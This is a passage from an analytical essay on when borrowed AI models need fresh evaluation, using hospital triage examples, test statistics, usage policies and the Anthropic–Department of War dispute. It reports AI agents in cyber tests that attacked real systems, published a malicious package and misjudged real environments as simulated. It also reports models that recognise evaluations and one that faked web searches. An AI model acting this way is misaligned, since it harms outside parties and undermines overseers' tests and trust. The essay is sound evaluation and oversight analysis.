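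The generated answers may not have been the only problem. In October 2022 NEDA passed on a complaint that Tessa was urging a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass said this reply came from the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) add in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that Tessa was never purely scripted, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the mood of users' comments. They conclude that nobody can assume results for a scripted chatbot will hold for a generative one, or that results for a generative one will still hold after an upgrade.

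Scripted chatbots can do well when they are used for the job and the users they were designed for. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) notes that a randomised trial had found the original Tessa effective. JEM, a scripted chatbot about body image and eating disorders, got high ratings in its first six months of public use, and users who answered a survey tended to report feeling better by the end of a session. The survey had no comparison group, and people who disliked JEM may not have stayed to answer it.

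These results can't be carried over to general or companion chatbots, which generate their replies and will discuss almost anything. A user who asks one of them for help with depression changes its purpose, perhaps in the middle of a conversation about something else. No hospital or charity is involved that could test the chatbot for the new use, so only its developer can. Tessa's case suggests that such a test should include questions from people who are already ill, for whom ordinary advice may be harmful.

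### Claude in a simulation that wasn't one

A deployment context can also change without anyone intending it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. It later found a fourth incident. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The weights and instructions were what the testers intended, but the model's actions could now affect real systems.

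Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 then published a malicious package in a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. An internal research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped once it recognised the mistake.

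Anthropic first described these as operational failures in which the models had apparently taken real systems for part of the simulation. By September it had revised this account. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company and assumed that attacking it was allowed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

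The false statement about the context put the models in a position to do harm, but Anthropic blames the harm itself on their reckless pursuit of the task and biased reading of the evidence. Operators make mistakes, so a model that is safe only when its operator describes the setting correctly is a poor candidate for any move.

All this happened during an evaluation, which is awkward for supporters of fresh evaluation. A simple check of whether the test machines could reach the internet would have prevented it. The models' recklessness was harder to find in advance. Anthropic did not foresee the incidents from its pre-release tests because none of them combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

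Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved in the same ways in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after describing their surroundings as simulated, and this time that description was correct. The test can show that a model will cause harm in a simulation, but it leaves some doubt about what the model would do outside one.

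### How often moved models work well

We can't answer this question from incident reports, because they cover only failures that someone noticed and made public. Nobody files a report when a hospital borrows a model and it works. Counting reports doesn't help either, because the count reflects how much attention an incident received rather than how many people were harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, links 46 reports to the Tessa incident, including Yahoo's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023).

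People can also miss failures they are looking for. Anthropic had complete records of its models' actions, yet its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious. An employer that screened its workers as in Move C would have no reason to search. The lack of a well-documented case like Move C is therefore weak evidence that such cases don't happen.

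The hospital studies come closer to an answer because they include successes as well as failures, but they cover few of the places that use these models. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems, all of which had researchers able to evaluate it. A small hospital without such staff is less likely to publish its results and less likely to have tuned the model well.

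## Designing the fresh evaluation

The hospital studies suggest that a borrowed model usually needs some local testing, but they don't establish how much. Repeating the whole evaluation after every change is impractical, so a hospital should decide beforehand which changes require new testing and how much.

### Changes that call for a test

For most purposes, the hospital needs only three levels of response: record the change and carry on, test only what the change affects, or test the whole system as if it were new. The table is a proposal, not an official scheme.

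| Change | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| None that affects the output | The hospital moves the model to another server | Record it, after checking that a few old messages get the same results |
| New affected people | Move A | Test accuracy on local messages |
| New language | The sorting tool starts to accept Arabic | Test everything that depends on language, including refusals |
| New weights | The hospital retrains or compresses the model | Repeat the existing tests |
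| New instructions or safeguards | A supplier rewrites the model's instructions | Repeat the tests of behaviour |
| New tools or autonomy | The model can book appointments | Test in full |
| Heavier consequences | Nurses stop reading low-ranked messages | Set a stricter pass mark, then see whether the old results meet it |
| New task | Move B | Test in full |

When several of these change together, as in Move B, the hospital should run a full test because the changes may interact. Move C would also need a full test, but someone should first decide whether the purpose is acceptable.

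Staff are likely to overlook changes to the instructions, because the model stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which models did office work, such as handling email and sales, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, from 18.8% to 8.0%. It made little difference for the newer GPT-6 Astra (3.4% without it and 3.0% with it), so a deployer can't estimate the effect of an instruction from its effect on an earlier model.

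A single instruction can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have accidental internet access. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out access more explicitly.

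It is worth repeating the old tests on new weights, even when the supplier presents them as a routine upgrade. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a set of requests related to biological misuse, unlike early versions of previous models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with all the filters on had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected. But a customer who assumed the early version would refuse without the filters, because the previous model had, would have been wrong.

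Compression also counts as a change of weights. Small clinics often compress models to run them on cheaper computers, and *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) cites studies in which compression introduced or worsened safety weaknesses.

Unlike most changes in how a tool is used, one that makes its errors more serious may leave the old test results accurate. A tool that misses one urgent message in ten still misses one in ten after nurses stop reading the low-ranked messages, but a missed patient may now get no answer. The hospital needs a new pass mark, and the old test may have had too few cases to show whether the tool meets it.

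### Reusing earlier results

The hospital should write down the conditions each earlier result depends on and discard the result if any of them has changed. In Move A, the second hospital can reuse a test showing that the software accepts only four outputs if it installs the same version. It has to repeat the accuracy measurement because accuracy depends on the patients and on how nurses define urgency. A test of how well the model resists attempts to extract training messages would still apply if the model moved to another locked server, but not if it were released for public download.

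A short check can support the decision to reuse a result. The second hospital could run 50 of the first hospital's test messages, using invented ones if privacy requires it, and confirm that the urgency levels match the first hospital's results. A match would show that the second hospital had installed the model correctly, but not that the model suited its patients.

Testing the parts of a system separately doesn't establish how the whole system will perform. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary built a system around a small language model. The system checks each request, chooses how to handle it, looks up evidence and then decides whether to release the answer. In one experiment, they left every safeguard in place but stopped the evidence from reaching the final check, and the accuracy of the release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A hospital that connected the same parts differently could have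 an unsafe system even if each part had a good test report.

OpenAI similarly limited the reuse of one of its own results. On 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, the newer GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treated this as evidence about use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose work is different.

### How many clean cases are enough

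Suppose the hospital prepares for Move B by having clinicians judge 300 of the model's replies, and they find no dangerous ones. The true rate of dangerous replies could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies are all safe is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, that gives

p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean cases, the bound is about 1%. With 3,000, it is about 0.1%. If the rate were above the bound, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty.

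If the hospital answers 200 messages a day, a 1% rate of dangerous replies means two every day. A test of 300 replies that finds no dangerous ones can't rule out that rate at the usual confidence level. Even 3,000 replies with no dangerous ones are compatible with one dangerous reply every five days. If the clinicians find a single dangerous reply among the 300, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.6%.

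The cases must also be independent and representative. Three hundred messages from 40 patients provide less evidence than 300 from 300 different patients, since one person tends to describe the same problem in the same words. If staff pick messages that are easy to judge, the bound applies only to easy messages.

To measure how often the sorting tool misses urgent messages, the hospital must also base its sample size on the number of urgent messages rather than the total. If 1% of messages are urgent, finding 300 urgent ones means reviewing about 30,000 messages, or five months of mail at 200 a day.

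The formula suits rare and serious failures. A tool expected to miss one urgent message in ten will miss some in the test, so the hospital should estimate the rate directly. If the tool catches 90 of 100 urgent messages, the estimated rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

AI companies face the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that a failure has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations if it occurs at a rate of about 0.003%. For rarer failures, a deployer has to search deliberately for the conditions that cause them or limit the damage they can do.

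### When urgent messages are rarer

A model can become much less useful at a new hospital without making more mistakes on either kind of message. Suppose the sorting tool flags 90% of urgent messages (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *u* the share of messages that are urgent, the share of flags that are right is

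s × u / [s × u + (1 − c) × (1 − u)].

At the first hospital, 20% of messages are urgent. The second hospital encourages patients to write about appointments and prescriptions, so only 1% of its messages are urgent.

| Per 1,000 messages | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 200 | 10 |
| Urgent and flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Urgent and missed | 20 | 1 |
| Not urgent but flagged | 40 | About 50 |
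| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 15% |
| Share of all messages judged correctly | 94% | 95% |

The last row shows why a hospital shouldn't rely on overall accuracy. After the unchanged model moves to a new setting, its accuracy rises slightly, but its flags go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

How much this matters depends on what the nurses do with the flags. If they only read flagged messages first, the second hospital has fewer flags and misses fewer urgent messages, so the tool may still be worth having. But if a nurse phones every patient whose message the model flags, about five calls in six will be unnecessary. Nurses who find that most flags are wrong may also stop hurrying to read them.

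Moving a model from the second hospital to the first is more dangerous. With the same sensitivity, a model that missed one urgent message per thousand at the second hospital would miss 20 per thousand at the first.

The second hospital can do this calculation before it runs the model if it knows roughly how many of its messages are urgent. It could then choose a different cut-off, as the hospitals using Epic's sepsis model had to. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the move. The sepsis and X-ray studies show that a model's ability to tell the two groups apart can also change, so the hospital still needs to test the model on its own messages.

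### Building the test

The hospital should test how the assistant handles requests outside its job as well as those within it. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats advice outside the declared scope as a risk even when the advice is correct. In one example, a user asks for a diagnosis from an assistant meant to explain the settings of clinical trial software. For Move B, the test should include requests to change a dose, questions about somebody else's records and harmless requests such as help with homework. As in OffTopicEval, some of the out-of-scope requests should look like part of the job, and the hospital should mix in ordinary questions within the job to catch needless refusals.

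For the rest of the test, real messages are better than invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method OpenAI uses before releasing a model. They take old conversations, remove identifying details, keep everything up to a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They then search the replies for new kinds of failure and count the known ones. After release, they repeat the measurements on real use to see how accurate the forecast was.

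Replaying old conversations was tested on four releases, with about 1.3 million conversations. For failures whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly forecast the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. Replay would also have exposed a failure that nobody had thought to test for, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

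The forecasts predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast put the calculator failure at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, not to changes in what users wrote. A hospital should therefore test the model inside the software it will use.

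The hospital could use this method for Move B by having the model answer last year's messages and asking clinicians to judge the replies, which no patient would see. But those patients were writing to a nurse, and people may write differently to a machine. Replaying one reply at a time also doesn't test how the model responds when a patient argues. In *BLINDSPOT*, GPT-4o failed far more often over whole conversations than in a single turn, so the hospital should add some conversations in which staff play insistent patients.

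If the model can use tools, the test needs a safe imitation of them. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' results, then asked a judge model which of two sessions, one real and one simulated, was real. The judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it could consult the original session, a copy of the files, past tool results and read-only services. A judge that was only guessing would choose it 50% of the time. For the hospital, a copy of the booking system filled with invented patients would serve the same purpose.

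Connecting a model under test to live systems is dangerous, as Anthropic's incidents and a similar one at AISI showed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking skills. Some of the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In such tests, AISI gives models access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do.

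After these tests, the hospital can run the model alongside its staff. In Move A, nurses would work as before for a few weeks while the model recorded its urgency levels without showing them to the nurses, much as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model. In Move B, a nurse would answer each patient while the model wrote its own reply in the background. A clinician could then compare the two replies without knowing which was which.

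A silent trial can't show how the model affects the staff, because they don't see its output. The hospital therefore needs a second stage, in which nurses see the urgency levels but also check some low-ranked messages chosen at random. For Move B, nurses would approve every reply before it went out, and the hospital would count how often they made serious corrections. It should decide in advance how many of these would end the trial.

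Checking has to continue after launch, even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more during the life of one model than between models, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation within a model may come from updates to its instructions. A hospital that tested only when it replaced the model would miss much of this variation.

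Hospitals can monitor the model with little effort by having nurses reread a random sample of unflagged messages. At the first hospital in the calculation, about 2.6% of the unflagged messages are urgent, so nurses who reread 60 a week should find about eight urgent ones in five weeks. Finding 20 would mean that something had changed. The hospital should also track the share of flags that nurses agree with, which would fall if urgent messages became rarer.

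### Models that recognise a test

A test is of little use if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

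A model may mention the possibility and then act as if the situation were real, so these figures don't measure how often suspicion changed its behaviour. Souly and colleagues also distinguished suspicion raised by an odd task from suspicion raised by something false in the model's surroundings, such as a tool that returns implausible results.

To find out whether the task or the test environment made models suspicious, Souly and colleagues ran ordinary programming tasks from AISI staff through the test software. The models could barely distinguish these sessions from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. They did much better when the sessions included chances for sabotage, which suggests that they recognized the test from the task. The researchers point out that the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use, so the result might still carry over. Suspicion caused by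 an artificial environment is a bigger problem because it would disappear after launch.

Williams and colleagues found a similar advantage in using realistic material. They had GPT-5.2 classify sessions by whether they were tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of sessions from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

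Replay may work less well for newer models that act as agents. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The comparison is rough because several models had produced the original sessions. On tasks where neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Recognising the test therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, unless the models also recognised tests without mentioning it in their reasoning.

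Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found mentions of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

None of these experiments involved a small model that assigns urgency levels, and such a model has little opportunity to behave strategically. The problem is more serious for Move B, especially if the hospital switches to a large general-purpose model. Using patients' real messages, with their spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences, helps in both cases. If the test needs a rare emergency, clinicians can alter a real message instead of writing one from scratch.

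### Small hospitals and interested testers

Many small deployers have too few local cases for a good test. A clinic that receives 50 messages a day, 1% of them urgent, would need about 600 days to collect 300 urgent ones.

Data from other sources can fill part of the gap. Sheahan and Carroll tested OpenAI's models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often 19 kinds of failure would occur in current use. On average, the predictions for three recent models were within a factor of about three of the real rates, even though the data were two to three years old. But the errors for six kinds of failure linked to tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

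A clinic could probably use another hospital's messages to look for common faults in a model's replies, such as invented facts. It should not use them to judge an assistant that books appointments in the clinic's own system. The other hospital's messages also cannot show how common urgent messages are at the clinic or what its nurses consider urgent.

Good figures on how much time repeat evaluations take are hard to find, so this is a rough estimate. If a clinician needs one minute to judge a message, the study by Basu and colleagues, in which three physicians judged each of 2,000 messages, would have taken 100 hours of physician time. A check for Move A with two clinicians each judging 300 messages would take ten hours. Most hospitals could spare that time, but if only 1% of messages are urgent, the sample would contain about three urgent ones. The hospital would learn how often the tool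 raises false alarms, but almost nothing about the urgent messages it misses.

The clinic can improve on this by searching its records for patients who went to an emergency department within two days of writing, since their messages are more likely to be urgent. This search would miss patients whom a nurse helped in time, so the clinic would have to allow for that in its estimate. Several clinics could also pool their messages and pay for one test, then each check a small local sample.

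Deployers increasingly have to do the fresh evaluation themselves. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary observe that when organisations run small models on their own computers, responsibility for safety shifts to them from the company that made the model. A clinic that runs its own model to save on fees may therefore also have to test it.

The people who run the test often want the model to pass. A manager who has promised a new service can choose easy messages, lower the pass mark after seeing the results, or stop testing when the results look good. The simplest protection is to set the cases, scoring and pass mark in writing before anyone sees a result. Williams and colleagues similarly froze their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

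Automated judges need checking too. When Souly and colleagues used a language model to look for sabotage, people reviewed a sample of the cases it flagged, and all of those were false alarms. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge the replies of models from four companies and acknowledged that it might be "marking its own homework". They got almost the same ranking with a second judge, but that was also an OpenAI model.

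Outside testers can find what insiders miss, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after getting access. A small hospital can't hire a specialist laboratory, but it can ask clinicians from another department to judge the cases and give them the authority to say no.

The developer's advantage in data is harder to overcome. Sheahan and Carroll note that the best evidence about a model's behaviour comes from private conversations that usually only its developer can see. A hospital that supplies a model to others has the same advantage on a smaller scale, which is another reason for it to share the model's known errors.

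### Paperwork and missed failures

A list of triggers for fresh evaluation may create paperwork without improving safety. Busy staff can copy last year's assessment and change the date, and they may learn to describe every change as minor. A hospital could then have complete records for a model that nobody had tested on its patients, and those records would make people overconfident in the model.

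This is a good argument against requiring a long document for every change. It is weaker against a graded scheme, in which a server move needs one line in a log and only a few changes need a full test. The forms are also less of a problem if each one must report a result, such as how many of the urgent messages tested the model caught. Someone can still invent a number, but that is more serious than copying a paragraph.

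The harm from not testing depends on whether staff also read the messages the model handles. Suppose a hospital receives 200 messages a day, 2% of them urgent, and the model's sensitivity falls unnoticed from 90% to 70% after Move A. The model will miss about 290 more urgent messages a year. Discovering that would justify ten hours of clinicians' time, or even 50. If nurses read everything the same day, most of those patients will wait a few hours longer, and a hospital might reasonably accept a modest test followed by regular checks. In Move B, no nurse would see the messages, so a full test is worth doing even if it delays the service by months.

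Delay can harm patients too. While the second hospital prepares its test, its nurses read messages in the order they arrive, so an urgent one may wait behind fifty requests for repeat prescriptions. This is another reason to keep the test for Move A small and to approve routine retraining in advance, as the FDA's change control plans allow.

The hospital should review its list of triggers once a year. If a trigger has led to ten tests and none changed a decision, the hospital can probably log that kind of change without running a test. If nurses found a failure that no trigger had caught, the hospital should add a trigger for it.

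## Keeping a model within its purpose

Suppose the second hospital's test goes well, and the first hospital agrees to share its model, but only for sorting messages. The first hospital then has to enforce that limit. A contract can forbid other uses and software can block some of them, but how well either works depends largely on who controls the computer that runs the model.

### Usage policies and licences

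A company that sells access to a model normally makes customers accept a usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses for all users, sets extra requirements for uses that carry a higher risk of harm to individuals, and gives guidelines for products such as consumer chatbots. A team at the company monitors use for violations, but it can do this only where it can see customers' requests.

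The first hospital could attach its purpose statement to a contract in the same way. The contract should also forbid passing on the weights and let the first hospital inspect the second one's records. But a contract binds only the parties to it. If someone at the second hospital sends the weights to an employer, the first hospital can sue the second but may have no contract claim against the employer.

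Some licences for open weights try to close this gap by applying the restrictions to every copy. In 2022 BigScience, an international research project, released a language model called BLOOM under a "responsible AI licence". Anyone may download, alter and share the model, but whoever shares it must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence forbids uses such as giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights.

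If the hospital had built its sorting tool on BLOOM, Move B would breach the licence even if the replies had passed every test. BigScience had good reason to be cautious about medical advice in 2022, but its ban has no exception for versions tested since then. A better clause would forbid medical advice until the model had met a stated standard for giving it in tests by clinicians.

The model's owner also has to discover a breach and be able to act on it. In 2024 a group of Chinese researchers, some of them from army institutes, described fine-tuning a version of Meta's Llama for military use, which Meta's terms forbade. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it couldn't take the weights back. Licences tend to become more permissive as people make new models from old ones, so a later user may never see the original restriction. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled. If it doesn't,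 a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The best-documented dispute over a usage policy is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, a new Pentagon strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two exclusions.

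In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal, because AI can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but thought today's models too unreliable to run them. He offered to work with the Department on improving their reliability.

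The objection to surveillance resembles the one to Move C, since a more capable model would make the harm worse. The objection to autonomous weapons is closer to the one to Move B, because better evidence could answer it. A contract could ban surveillance permanently and require the model to pass a test before anyone uses it in a weapon.

The Department held that the law, not the supplier, should determine what the armed forces do with a model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told the Department that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, that is a serious practical objection to a narrow purpose, because a commander may have no time to call. Amodei answered that the law hasn't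 caught up with what AI makes possible, so "any lawful use" permits too much.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Department sent its formal letter days later. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter affected customers only where they used Claude directly in the Department's contracts. Anthropic still puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

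Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions. On 27 August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

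On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

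The California case also showed how little Anthropic could do to enforce its terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described them as "a purely contractual limit" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the Department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. In this respect the Department's copy was more like downloaded weights than a hosted service, except that Anthropic knew who had it.

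OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day of Hegseth's announcement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement that relies less on the contract. OpenAI hosts the models in the cloud, runs and updates the software that checks how the Department uses them, and involves staff with security clearance. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't cover. OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks the terms.

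The contract's wording limits the models less than the architecture does. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen the limit. On 2 March the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

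Reuters also quotes the appeals court's concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. That concern applies more to a hosted model than to the one Anthropic supplied, which the company could not switch off, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A supplier that can enforce limits on how its model is used can also interrupt the service, so the customer has to trust it not to do so without good reason.

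Hospitals would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the first hospital ran the model for the second, it could stop any misuse within minutes, but cutting off access could also leave the second hospital's nurses with an unsorted inbox. The contract should require notice and a chance to correct minor breaches, and allow an immediate cut-off only for uses as harmful as Move C.

### Instructions, filters and detectors

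The easiest technical limit to add is a written instruction telling the model what to decline. In the tests of off-topic questions, instructions helped some models a great deal but made others refuse legitimate requests. A filter is separate software that checks each request or reply and blocks those it classifies as unsuitable. The hospital's rule allowing only four outputs is stricter than either, because it doesn't depend on interpreting what a message means.

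A limit designed for one group of users may also be wrong for another. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A hospital that uses a model built for others should therefore check what its filters reject as well as what they let through.

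In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tried to recognise off-topic requests from the activity inside two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to translate each layer's activity into features, many of which people can interpret, such as references to company takeovers. For each request, they kept the ten strongest features in every layer.

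They then counted, using only examples from the permitted domain, how often each feature in one layer followed each feature in the layer before. If *p(j | i)* is the estimated probability of feature *j* following feature *i*, each pair of features in a new request contributes

−log p(j | i),

which is large when the pair is rare in the permitted domain. The average over all pairs and layers is the request's score, and the detector rejects requests that score above a chosen threshold. It needs no examples of forbidden requests, which is useful because nobody can list everything a patient might ask.

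The table shows the share of legitimate requests that the detector rejected when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of off-topic ones. The older method in the comparison measures how much more probable a text is under a model fine-tuned on the permitted domain than under the original model.

| Permitted domain and off-topic requests | New method, 2B | New method, 9B | Older method, 2B | Older method, 9B |
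|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; long film reviews | 62% | 34% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Music, books and films; weather and restaurants | 15% | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| One category of news; the other three (average) | 36% | 47% | 73% | 75% |
| 150 kinds of everyday request; anything else | 83% | 48% | 56% | 64% |

The new method was clearly better than the older one only at separating categories of news. The older one was nearly perfect when the off-topic texts were very different from the on-topic ones, and neither method was usable with 150 narrow kinds of request. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to tell many of those requests apart. This is a problem for Move B, where the hospital might want the model to answer "When should I take my tablets?" but not "Can I take two?"

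Even with a false rejection rate of 15%, a hospital that received 200 suitable messages a day would wrongly reject 30 of them, while one off-topic message in twenty would still get through. The hospital could accept this if rejected messages went to a nurse, but not if patients just got a refusal. Shaheen and Mendelson also warn that false rejections may affect some groups of users more than others. Patients who write in dialect or make many spelling mistakes are an obvious group to check.

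Some errors occurred because the categories overlap. When the permitted domain was business news, the science and technology articles that the detector accepted most readily were mostly about company earnings. A better detector wouldn't help much, because people could reasonably disagree about where those articles belong. The hospital would need a clearer purpose statement before expecting software to apply it.

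### Data that only one model can read

Another approach restricts the data instead of the model. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter an image so that only the one authorised model can still classify it. The paper presents this as a way to enforce purpose limitation after data have left their owner's control.

The method exploits the first step of a neural network, which multiplies the input *x* by a table of weights *W*. Many changes to the input have almost no effect on the result. If the data owner adds noise *δ* chosen so that *Wδ* is close to zero, then

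W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ ≈ Wx.

The noise therefore barely affects the authorised model. Another model has different first-layer weights, so the same noise doesn't cancel out, and it obscures the image.

In one test, the typical size of the noise equalled the image's whole range of brightness. The authorised model, ResNet-50, still classified 80.2% of images correctly, compared with 80.3% without the noise. The other models fell to about 0.1%, the same as guessing among a thousand categories. Other models also did badly when Wang and colleagues tried to remove the noise or retrained them on the altered images.

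To calculate the noise, the data owner needs access to the authorised model's weights, which many companies would refuse to give. People can't read the altered data, so the hospital would also have to keep ordinary copies for its nurses. The main experiments used images. Wang and colleagues describe how to apply the method to language models, but it would still need to be tested on patients' messages.

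The more basic limitation is that the encoding ties data to a set of weights, not to a purpose. An exact copy of the authorised model can read the data wherever it runs, and its operator can use the results for anything. In Move C the employer already has its workers' messages in readable form, so it would have no reason to encode them. The method is better suited to a hospital that sends scans to an outside company for analysis by a particular model and wants to stop the company from feeding them to other models.

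### Hosted models and public weights

Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing, as the experiments on weakened refusals showed. In *Beyond Training*, a review of twenty ways to control models in use, Ansari (2026) writes that fine-tuning removes limits inside the model, while controls on the platform that runs it can persist. For example, a hosting company can let a customer fine-tune a model and still check every request with a filter that the customer can't change. But the platform's operator has to cooperate, and Ansari treats open weights that people run themselves as a gap in coverage.

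The hospital could host the model, publish it, or give a copy to one known partner, much as Anthropic did with the Department.

| | Provider hosts the model | Known customer has a copy | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a breach | Provider can check requests, if the contract and privacy law allow | Provider depends on inspections or a whistleblower | Owner usually learns by chance |
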